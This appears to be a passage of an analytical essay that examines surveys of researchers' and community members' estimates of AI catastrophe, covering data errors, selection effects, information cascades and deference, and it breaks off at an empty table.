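If 71% of a group give an outcome more than a 10% chance, their median must be above 10%, so it can't be 5%. The figures for an extremely good outcome conflict in the opposite direction. If only 41% of the people who had thought a lot about the question gave it more than a 10% chance, their median must be at most 10%, so it can't be 15%.

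Both contradictions disappear if the 41% and the 71% were swapped. A smaller one remains, because if the median among people who had thought little was exactly 10%, 68% of them can't have given an extremely good outcome more than 10%, though they could have given it at least 10%. Elsewhere in the paper, Grace and colleagues describe one set of results both as "at least 10%" and as "greater than" 10%, so they probably meant "at least" here.

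The total for the whole sample also suggests that the two figures were exchanged. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question, 37.8%, or about 1,022, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the table is right as printed, about 1,001 of them belong to its two groups. That leaves only 21 of the other 970 respondents, or 2%, which is hard to believe because these people had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount. If the two figures are switched, the table's groups account for 667 people, which leaves 355 of the other 970, or 37%. That falls between the 34% for people who had thought little and the 41% for people who had thought a lot.

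The likely cause is therefore that two figures were swapped, although only the individual answers can confirm it. The same numbers appear in both the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues and the October 2025 journal version.

In the printed table, people who had thought a lot about AI are more than twice as likely as the others to see a substantial chance of disaster, and much less likely to see a substantial chance of an excellent outcome. In the corrected version, they are only slightly more likely to see a substantial chance of disaster (41% compared with 34%) and no less likely to see a substantial chance of an excellent outcome (71% compared with 68%). The seven-point gap is about 2.9 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the three-point gap could easily be. The link would be more secure if the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey showed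 a similar pattern.

Grace and colleagues also use the link to defend their survey against the finding that people give far lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events. They argue that researchers who have thought about AI risk should have more practice with small probabilities, yet these researchers gave higher estimates. The corrected figures still support this argument, but much less strongly.

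### Does thinking cause worry?

Grace and colleagues interpret the link cautiously, saying that thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think about AI because it already worries them.

The whole gap could arise because worried researchers are slightly more likely to think hard about the subject, even if thinking about it changed nobody's mind. In the corrected table, about 68% of the people who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome had thought a lot about the subject, compared with about 62% of those who gave less than 10%.

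What people read could also affect their estimates. Worried people wrote most of the long books and essays on AI risk, since people who see no danger have little reason to write about it at length. A month of reading these works might raise anyone's estimate, whether or not the arguments are good.

These explanations lead to different predictions about people who have not yet studied the subject. If worry leads people to study it, those who later do so should already give higher estimates than their colleagues, and giving a reading list to people chosen at random should change their estimates very little. If thinking about the subject reveals good reasons for concern, people chosen at random should become more worried, even when their list includes the best skeptics. If the slant of the reading drives the estimates, they should become more worried after reading pessimists and less worried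 after reading skeptics.

The explanations can also reinforce each other. A researcher who is slightly worried might read one alarming essay, become more worried and look for another. A survey taken afterwards would find a well-read person with a high estimate, but couldn't show how high the estimate was before the reading.

Even if people's estimates rose after they read arguments on both sides, this would show only that the arguments for danger are persuasive. Those arguments could still be wrong, as many persuasive arguments about the future have been.

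### Five minutes of reading

Field came closest to the right kind of test. In the survey of 111 AI experts, software assigned each person at random to one of four short texts, which took less than five minutes to read. Three were warnings:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, on why advanced AI might not do what people want
- part of Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies
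- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which describes a dramatic near future

The fourth text, for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading.

Afterwards they were slightly less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more likely to think technical researchers should be concerned about them. Either change could have been due to chance. Field also found that very different texts, such as Aschenbrenner's and the WIRED article, had similar effects. If an article that never mentions extinction moves people as much as a warning does, the small changes may have come from answering the same questions twice.

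The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes in a rating have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the average change after a warning would have to differ from the average change after the WIRED article by about half a point to be distinguishable from chance. Half a point is more than a quarter of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

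Dropout could also have affected the result. If some people left because the text annoyed them, those who remained were easier to persuade than the full group, and the true effect was even smaller.

Respondents rated Russell's excerpt as the most convincing, but it didn't change their views much either. They may have agreed with it already. The AI Impacts survey summarized the same essay, whose main point is that an advanced AI may do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result nobody wanted. In 2023, 54% of the researchers who answered called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

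Others rejected what they read. One respondent objected that the text extrapolated from a few data points and wrote that anyone who could predict the future this way would be rich from the stock market. Another wrote that it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so someone's estimate of catastrophe could have risen from 5% to 8% without changing their ratings. Five minutes is also too short to count as "a lot" of thought, and Field didn't follow up to see whether opinions changed later. Because no text argued against the risk, even a large effect couldn't have shown whether people respond to good arguments or to whichever side they happen to read.

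### An evening at Harvard

A longer event had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

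About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after the event. They answered the extinction-or-disempowerment question by choosing one of seven bands. Their median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the band midpoints, rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median exaggerates the change because it can only move a whole band at a time. Most of the audience (54 people) chose the same band both times, while 29 chose a higher band the second time and six chose a lower one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a result this lopsided toward higher bands would happen by chance only about once in 17,000 tries.

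| How much people had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who said they had known least about the subject moved most. One would expect this if the arguments had an effect, because these people were hearing them for the first time. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior exposure only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might decide that they had known only "a little" before, and someone who had heard none might decide that they had known a great deal. This could produce some of the pattern in the table even if everyone had arrived with the same knowledge.

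Before the event, people's estimates had no significant correlation with how much they had already heard about the subject, although a weak link could go unnoticed among 89 people. This is puzzling because, if an hour of argument adds 12 points to a newcomer's estimate, people who had already heard a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. After the event, those who had known least tended to give the highest estimates.

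One possible reason is that newcomers who attend a talk about human extinction may come because they are already worried, while people who have followed the subject for years might attend out of habit or professional interest. Before the talk, 93% of the whole audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Comparing well-read and less well-read people within such an audience could easily hide a link that exists among people in general.

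The effect of a talk may also wear off. The people who had heard a great deal may each have gained 12 points at some earlier event and lost them over the following months. Kestin and Soares surveyed people only on the night, so the results can't show whether the newcomers kept their new estimates.

The study also had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a talk by a skeptic. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker co-wrote the study and so had an interest in the result, though the counts of who moved up and down leave little room for interpretation.

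Missing answers are a smaller problem. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. If none of the forty changed their estimates, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The average rise would be zero only if they had lowered their estimates by an average of 14 points.

The audience's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence than others. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. It probably is, but a one-sided talk can also make people more confident, so the increase doesn't show that the new beliefs are better.

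The contrast with Field's experiment is harder to explain by lack of knowledge alone, because most of Field's respondents were also unfamiliar with basic ideas from AI safety, yet reading about AI risk barely changed their views. They were technical experts who had agreed to take a survey, whereas the Harvard newcomers were mostly members of the public who had chosen to hear the case for danger. The newcomers also spent an hour with a live speaker, while Field's respondents spent five minutes with a text. Since the two studies also measured different things, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

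### When estimates fall

Someone who studies a question fairly should sometimes end up with a lower estimate, because their current estimate should already allow for any rise they can foresee. When nearly everyone who changes their mind moves in the same direction, as happened at Harvard, either people had underestimated how strong the arguments would be or the event favored one side.

The ten self-described experts at Harvard were the only group in which nobody raised their estimate. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have taken more from the counterarguments, such as the point about language models and human values. But only two of the ten lowered their estimates. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so. People in the audience of a public lecture who call themselves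 experts may also not be researchers.

Concerned participants in the 2023 debate had presumably thought about AI risk for far longer than the Harvard audience, and they also lowered their median estimate. The two sides still hardly converged.

People who have worked on AI for longer tend to give lower estimates, while those who have thought more about its social impacts tend to give higher ones. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was below average among people with at least five years in their current field (54.4%), at least ten (51.4%) and at least 20. The two patterns don't conflict, because a career in computer vision, for example, may involve very little thought about extinction. But they suggest that familiarity with the technology isn't what makes people worried.

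People who lower their estimates may also be hard to find. A researcher who reads about AI risk for two weeks and decides it is negligible will probably go back to other work, while one who decides it is serious may keep reading for years. Even if studying the question lowered as many estimates as it raised, a survey would then find the highest estimates among the people who had studied it longest.

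## Do members of the effective altruist and rationalist communities give higher estimates?

Many of the people who read about AI risk for years belong to effective altruism or the rationalist community, two overlapping movements whose members wrote much of the material on the subject. The movements' leading figures give far higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe than AI researchers in general. It is harder to tell how worried ordinary members are, because the movements' own surveys are mostly about other topics.

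Effective altruism began as an effort to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. Members originally concentrated on global health and poverty, but many came to think that AI could kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the very distant future matter most, place great value on even a small reduction in that danger. Critics reply that this concern distracts from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

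The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that opened in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote its founding essays, known as the Sequences. He was already worried about AI, so the site discussed it from the start, but AI became a large share of the discussion only in the early 2020s. In LessWrong's December 2023 census of its users, 28% considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "sorta".

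### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people agreed to share their answers publicly. Half of them answered between 14% and 50%. Their risk estimates correlated weakly with their AGI timelines.

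| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk on AI risk, 2026 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | 40–60% | 51% |

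The attendees' median is five times that of the AI researchers, but their mean is only 2.4 times as high, because a minority of researchers also give very high answers. The groups differ most at the low end. Nobody at the Summit answered below 5%, while at least half the researchers answered 5% or less.

The Summit's figures look less unusual when compared with the public's. The self-selected Harvard audience gave higher estimates even before the talk. When pollsters asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

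Some of the gap between attendees and researchers comes from the question, which wasn't limited to AI. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and said such a future might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

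The same person can give a much higher chance of AI takeover than of human extinction. In a discussion of the results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period (0.35 × 0.25).

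### Did the invitations favor one group?

After the organizers published the results, a reader objected that they had invited people who already held the ideas common in a few shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The reader guessed that this group does perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The reader said the organizers had given attendees memos by some of the group's most central people, polled the attendees, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

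One organizer agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who care about it, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and some memos the organizers had first promoted got fewer votes than others. The organizer also thought, without full data, that many attendees had answered the survey before reading the memos.

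The memos probably influenced respondents' answers about priorities more than their risk estimates. The critic's main example was a set of memos on people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents did want more work on that problem. Someone who has thought about extinction for ten years is less likely to change their estimate because of a memo.

The choice of guests could affect the estimates a good deal, but the direction is not obvious. Another commenter named five groups outside the dominant one: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning, people who study how many AIs and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about half of these were decently represented.

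Some of the missing people would have raised the average. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the five respondents from MIRI had a mean of 80% on a somewhat broader question. Ten more guests with that mean would have raised the Summit's average from 34% to 41%. Ten academics with the AI researchers' mean of 14% would instead have lowered it to 31%. A third commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms and don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Their absence presumably raised the average.

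### What do ordinary members think?

In the 2024 edition of the largest survey of effective altruists, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that AI risk tied with global health and poverty for first place. About 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority, and 35% called AI risk a top priority. Global health and poverty was clearly ahead in 2015, but ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since the survey first included it.

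These ratings can't be turned into probabilities. A longtermist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might rank AI first because so many future lives depend on it, while someone who puts it at 20% might rank AI lower because they think extra money wouldn't help. The Summit attendees, for example, gave a median estimate of 25%, but on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

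Pedersen and Moss found evidence that people's values matter to the priority they give AI. Those who gave AI a high priority were more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most in doing good, and that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds. These beliefs, and a willingness to take long shots, were more closely linked to the priority people gave AI than to the priority they gave other existential risks.

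In the December 2023 LessWrong census, 493 people estimated the chance that humanity would avoid a catastrophe, from AI or any other cause, that kills more than 90% of people before 2100. The median answer was 65% and the mean was 58%. These imply a median of 35% and a mean of 42% for the catastrophe itself, both higher than at the Summit.

The true figures are probably lower, because one reader noticed that anyone skimming the question could easily answer it backwards. If one respondent in five did so, and their real views were like everyone else's, the mean m for catastrophe would satisfy

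0.8 × (1 − m) + 0.2 × m = 0.576,

which gives about 37%. The median could have moved further. A quarter of the converted answers are 70% or higher, and some of those people must have meant 30% or lower.

The census organizer reversed the question for 2024, but the new version contained two negatives and drew another complaint. LessWrong's *Surveys* page lists that census's results under March 2025, so the 2023 figures are not the newest. The 2023 figures also measure worry about AI specifically poorly, since a respondent could have been thinking mainly of engineered pandemics.

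### Members with low estimates

Members of both communities disagree about the risk. At the Summit, nine people put it at 70% or more, while a quarter of attendees put it at 14% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the concerned group for the 2023 debate largely through effective altruists, and one member of that group gave a final estimate of only 2.4%.

Ordinary members appear to vary more than the leaders. In the LessWrong census, 407 people were asked whether claims that the world will soon end are "always hyperbolic and exaggerated". The median respondent disagreed, but at least a quarter agreed. Some respondents to the 2024 effective altruism survey thought AI risk should get no resources. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers a separate sample from the same year, reports lukewarm support for making longtermist causes the movement's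 main focus.

More committed effective altruists seem to take AI risk more seriously. Those who described themselves as highly or considerably engaged gave it a higher priority than the rest did, and wanted 39% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* warned against inferring too strong a relationship between engagement and priorities, because surveys measure priorities imperfectly and leave out some influences on them.

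### Members and non-members in the same sample

Comparing Summit attendees with AI researchers mixes up the effects of community, profession, question and year. A fairer test would compare members with non-members who do similar work and answered the same question at the same time.

The 2022 forecasting tournament comes closest to answering this question. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, which gives some idea of how much of the gap between the two groups' estimates involvement in the movement could explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline results don't compare attendees with non-attendees.

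Suppose that attending meetups goes with an estimate k times as high, and that experts and superforecasters are otherwise alike. If we average the estimates on a logarithmic scale, the ratio between the two groups would be

k^(0.42 − 0.09) = k^0.33.

If attendees gave estimates ten times as high as non-attendees, the experts' typical estimate would be about 2.1 times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2100, the AI experts' estimate was actually about eight times the superforecasters'. Attendance could explain that whole difference only if attendees gave estimates more than 500 times as high as non-attendees, which would put the typical attendee's estimate above 100%.

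This seems to rule out community as the whole explanation, but the 42% is for experts on all subjects, and the share among the 30 or so AI experts may have been higher. If it was 70%, community could be the whole explanation with a k of about 30. Non-attendees would then be at roughly 0.3% and attendees at 8%, which are quite believable figures. The institute has already asked about attendance, so it could settle this by splitting each group's forecasts into those of attendees and non-attendees.

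Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the attendees would include people who went to a single meetup but not people who have read the movement's books for years without meeting another member. Respondents to the LessWrong census report both whether they are effective altruists and how likely they think a catastrophe is, so their answers could provide a second test, although all of them already use the site.

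### Why might members be more worried?

People who already worry about AI may be more likely to join these communities. In another edition of the *EA Survey*, 31.5% of respondents thought they probably wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't worked on the causes they cared about most at the time, while 57.2% thought they probably would have. Those causes include poverty and animal welfare, so the share who came because of AI must be smaller than 31.5%.

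Fear of AI doesn't seem to bring most people to LessWrong either. In the 2023 census, 28.5% of respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel by Yudkowsky, and 16% through Scott Alexander's blogs. Only 4% had come from an effective altruism site. Some of the novel's readers may already have been worried about AI, but that probably wasn't why they read it.

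A community can also become more worried about AI because less worried people leave. Suppose 100 people join a community and half of them are worried about AI. If 80% of the worried people stay but only 40% of the others do, two-thirds of the remaining members will be worried, although nobody has changed their mind. This could also explain why the most engaged effective altruists care most about AI, since people who care about it have more reason to stay involved.

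Pedersen and Moss found no substantial relationship between the year members joined the movement and how they would divide resources between causes. If the movement had changed mainly by recruiting a different kind of person, recent joiners should favor longtermist causes more than earlier ones do. The finding fits better with members changing their minds, or with unconvinced members leaving. Members might have changed their minds because of the movement's arguments, or because of ChatGPT, which people outside the movement also saw.

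Members share a body of arguments. In the census, 38% said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, a collection of hundreds of essays. LessWrong could check whether reading them raises people's estimates, because the census includes a question about reading them and an optional key that lets the organizer match a respondent's answers across years.

Social pressure would produce much the same pattern. Members whose friends and employers take AI catastrophe seriously may be reluctant to call it negligible. "Echo chamber" was a common answer when the census asked for the worst thing about LessWrong. But 60% of respondents had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 73% said that, apart from meetups, seeing other members in person was not part of their everyday life. If pressure from friends matters a lot, those people should give lower estimates than members who see each other every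 week. Effective altruists who gave AI a high priority tended to reject the idea that the community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. It is impossible to tell from the survey whether they think independently or defer to each other instead.

Members would probably say that they are more worried because they are better informed. They took advanced AI seriously long before most people, and progress since then has been faster than most forecasters expected. But a good record of predicting AI progress wouldn't prove that this is why they are more worried, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship in the 2022 tournament between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk.

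The LessWrong census included a small test of how well respondents judge their own knowledge. It asked them to estimate the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity, which is 185 kilograms, and the probability that their estimate was within 10% of the truth. On average they gave themselves a 22% chance, but only about 12% were within that range. Respondents also gave a median probability of 60% that GPT-5 would be released by the end of 2024, and OpenAI released it in August 2025. Two questions are far too few to judge a community's forecasting, and the release date depended partly on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5.

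## How much do people copy each other's estimates?

Effective altruists and rationalists worry about copying each other's views, so they distinguish between "independent impressions" and "all-things-considered beliefs". A person's independent impression is what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's opinion. It can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the fact that somebody clever accepts the conclusion. Their all-things-considered belief also takes into account who disagrees with them and how much they trust those people. Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) advises people to keep track of both, act on the all-things-considered belief, and say which one they are reporting. The AI Impacts and Summit surveys don't specify which one to report, so their results are probably a mixture.

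The two numbers can be far apart. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, an essay from mid-2026, the writer goes through 11 reasons why AI might not cause a catastrophe and arrives at an independent impression of 42.22%. But in a survey that year, the median superforecaster gave only a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The writer gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

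0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.4%.

A year earlier, the writer's independent impression was 37.5% and the published figure was 3.38%. The writer discounted the impression more heavily then, partly out of trust in superforecasters and partly because people inside AI companies and governments seemed calm. The old discount would have reduced the later impression of 42.22% to about 4%, so nearly all of the fivefold rise in the published figure came from deferring less. The writer admits that the 60% weight is also a judgment call. Applying it to the logarithm of the odds instead of the probabilities would give about 5%.

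### How a cascade starts

Copying can mislead a whole group even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, and both are equally likely at the outset. Several people study the question in private, and each person's evidence has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer. They then announce "high" or "low" in turn, each having heard the earlier announcements.

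1. Ana's evidence points to high, so she says "high".
2. Ben's evidence also points to high, and he says "high" too.
3. Cara's evidence points to low. But Ana's and Ben's findings each double the odds that the danger is high, while hers only halves them. The odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favor of high, so she says "high".
4. Dev's evidence points to low as well. He realizes that Cara would have said "high" whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her and faces the same odds as she did. He says "high".

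Everyone after Dev is in the same position. A hundred people may all say "high" based on two people's evidence, even though none of them has made a mistake. Economists call this an information cascade. If people follow their own evidence whenever the odds are even, the cascade is wrong one time in five. A majority vote based on a hundred people's private evidence would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

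Stating probabilities should help. Ana would have said 67%, Ben 80% and Cara 67%, and Dev could have worked out from the drop from 80% to 67% that Cara's evidence pointed the other way. This only works if people give exact figures and others know how they reached them. Others can learn much less from "more than 10%", and even less from a signature on a petition.

People also count the same opinion twice. *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (Nanda, 2022) gives an example in which Nanda works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is skeptical of Alice alone, but he sees that two people agree and works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three people who agree. Bob has made a mistake, because Nanda was only repeating Alice's opinion.

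### How many experts are there really?

Suppose two people both start by giving AI catastrophe a 1% chance, and both end at 10% after studying it. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. If they found different evidence, somebody who trusts them both should multiply the odds by 11 twice, which gives 121:99, or a 55% chance. If one of them copied the other, the answer is still 10%. (Had they both started at 50% and come down to 10% on separate evidence, the combined answer would be about 1%, so it also matters where people began.)

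Most groups are somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Let n people give estimates whose errors all have variance σ², where an error is the distance from the estimate that all the existing evidence would support. Let ρ be the average correlation between two people's errors. The variance of the group's average is then σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For m fully independent people it would be σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

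m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Error correlation (ρ) | Effective number, 59 people | Effective number, 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The sample sizes come from the 2026 Summit survey and the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the correlations are only illustrative. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the 59 Summit attendees count as about three independent people. The thousands of AI researchers count as hardly more, because m, the equivalent number of independent people, can never exceed 1/ρ.

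If the attendees' answers were independent, their mean of 34% would have a standard error of about 3 points. If the correlation between answers (ρ) were 0.3, the standard error would be about 16 points. The wide spread of the answers doesn't rule out a shared error, because such an error would move all the answers together and leave the spread unchanged.

Nobody can measure ρ for catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer, but it is probably well above zero. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on all four AI questions scored by 2025. Copying is only one possible cause of shared errors, since people who have never met can make the same mistake after reading the same misleading book.

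### Whom do people defer to?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey about when advanced AI will arrive. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most on this question. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy known for an influential report on AI timelines, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The survey's organizers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky used similar assumptions and arguments, so some people who named different authorities were relying on much the same reasoning.

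Many respondents said they relied on themselves, but they may have overstated their independence. One reader suggested that they wanted to seem independent, even to themselves. One respondent later admitted that they had perhaps claimed an independent view when much of it came from spending time with a group and picking up its beliefs. The respondents were also volunteers, and the survey didn't measure how much weight they gave each person they named.

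In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), Clarke suspected that everything the community knew about timelines came from the same ten or so people, and that discussions of P(doom) had a similar problem. One reader remembered asking over a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI would soon reach a certain milestone. They said they had heard it from smart people they trusted, and a couple of those people traced it to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Their opinions apparently had a single source, although Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later.

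Another reader of Clarke's essay thought that people often defer without noticing. They hear a technical reason why AI is a certain number of years away and believe they have weighed it, when they have only trusted the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments. A third reader said that members of the community dismiss critics such as Gary Marcus so firmly that Marcus's doubts make them expect AGI sooner. Copying and reflexive opposition could both push a group's members toward the same number.

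The evidence on catastrophe estimates themselves is mostly anecdotal. In one forum discussion, a reader noticed that a researcher's suggested figure resembled Toby Ord's 10%. The reader proposed, as a rule of thumb, about 10% for anyone convinced by the classic arguments and about 1% for anyone who isn't but still expects AI to become very powerful. A newcomer who was convinced by those arguments and followed the rule would report 10% without making their own estimate.

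Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, noted that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see more risk from AI, and suspected social pressure. A critic replied that the rest of society puts stronger pressure on people to dismiss the risk, because it sounds like science fiction, and that it helps to have friends who will discuss it seriously. Both explanations could be right for different people.

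In the same discussion, someone who lived outside the Bay Area described deferring "at a discount" to worried experts and ending up near 5%. They pointed out that this gives the experts a reason to exaggerate, so that people who discount their numbers end up with the right estimate. Another participant asked why so many people choose 5% when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, and suspected that the figure just means "can't rule it out".

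Round numbers are ambiguous evidence of copying, because people who guess tend to guess round numbers whether or not they have heard anyone else's estimate. A person who privately believes 7% and one who believes 14% may both say 10% and so appear to agree. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)).

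Prominent people in contact with one another also disagree too much for simple copying to be common. The estimates in a list by Scott Alexander, which SSC Podcast (2023) broadcast in March, ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky, with the philosopher William MacAskill at 3% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%. Ordinary members, who have less time to study the question, may well copy more.

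### Beliefs about what insiders believe

Most people hear claims about specialists' estimates rather than the estimates themselves, and those claims are harder to check. A reader of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* objected to a suggestion that most safety researchers thought catastrophe very likely. Few researchers had published figures, and the reader feared that such claims had already led newcomers to raise their estimates out of respect for people whose views they didn't know.

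A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* worried, conversely, that effective altruists understated the risk in public. The commenter recalled writing in 2017, based on private correspondence, that more than 80% of specialists put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

Two surveys of safety researchers in 2021 had medians of 30% and 10%. In the second, no more than half the respondents can have answered above 10%, so the 80% was probably too high for the field as a whole, although it may have been right for the people who had written to the commenter. Anyone who raised their estimate in 2017 because of that claim was deferring to a consensus that may not have existed.

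### The case for deferring

Nanda has done more than most people to form independent views, but doubts that this makes a person more accurate. Nanda argues that it isn't hard to find several people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and to adopt the average of their views. Whether AGI is an existential risk is a harder question than most PhD topics, and a PhD takes years. *Concrete advice for forming inside views on AI safety* calls a view with no deference "wildly impractical".

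Suppose a specialist's typical error is half a newcomer's, and their errors are unrelated. If the newcomer's error has a variance of 4, the specialist's has a variance of 1. The best weighted average of their estimates gives the specialist four-fifths of the weight and has an error variance of 0.8. The newcomer can therefore get nearly all the available improvement, with no effort, by copying the specialist. Copying does harm when the newcomer reports the copied number as a second opinion.

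That is why Aird recommends acting on one belief while being willing to report another. A participant in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* tries to do this, giving figures close to their own impression to avoid "deference cascades", but finds the two beliefs hard to separate after so many conversations with other researchers. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts for their own models and discouraged them from deferring to others. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the interviews leave out the most pessimistic models.

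One reader of Aird thinks people should also act on their independent impressions. If everybody did, the community's careers would be spread across its members' views in roughly the right proportions, whereas if everybody deferred, they might all base their careers on the same view.

The calculation also assumes that the newcomer can recognize a specialist. Nanda suggests asking whether a supposed expert would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians would, because other people check their proofs, while moral philosophers mostly wouldn't. By that test, experts on AI catastrophe are much closer to the philosophers, since none of them has had an estimate checked against what happened.

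When authorities have no track record, people defer to the ones who already seem sensible to them. The skeptics in the 2023 debate would have followed superforecasters and ignored alignment researchers. This deference brings estimates closer within a community but can leave the gap between communities just as wide.

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, after their colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers posted warnings on X. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Three weeks later, Reuters reported on a set of videos in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance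 of extinction at 10% or more.

Newport found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Read in order, the statements look as if each person was encouraged by the one before, though the same people's earlier statements complicate that interpretation.

| Person | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
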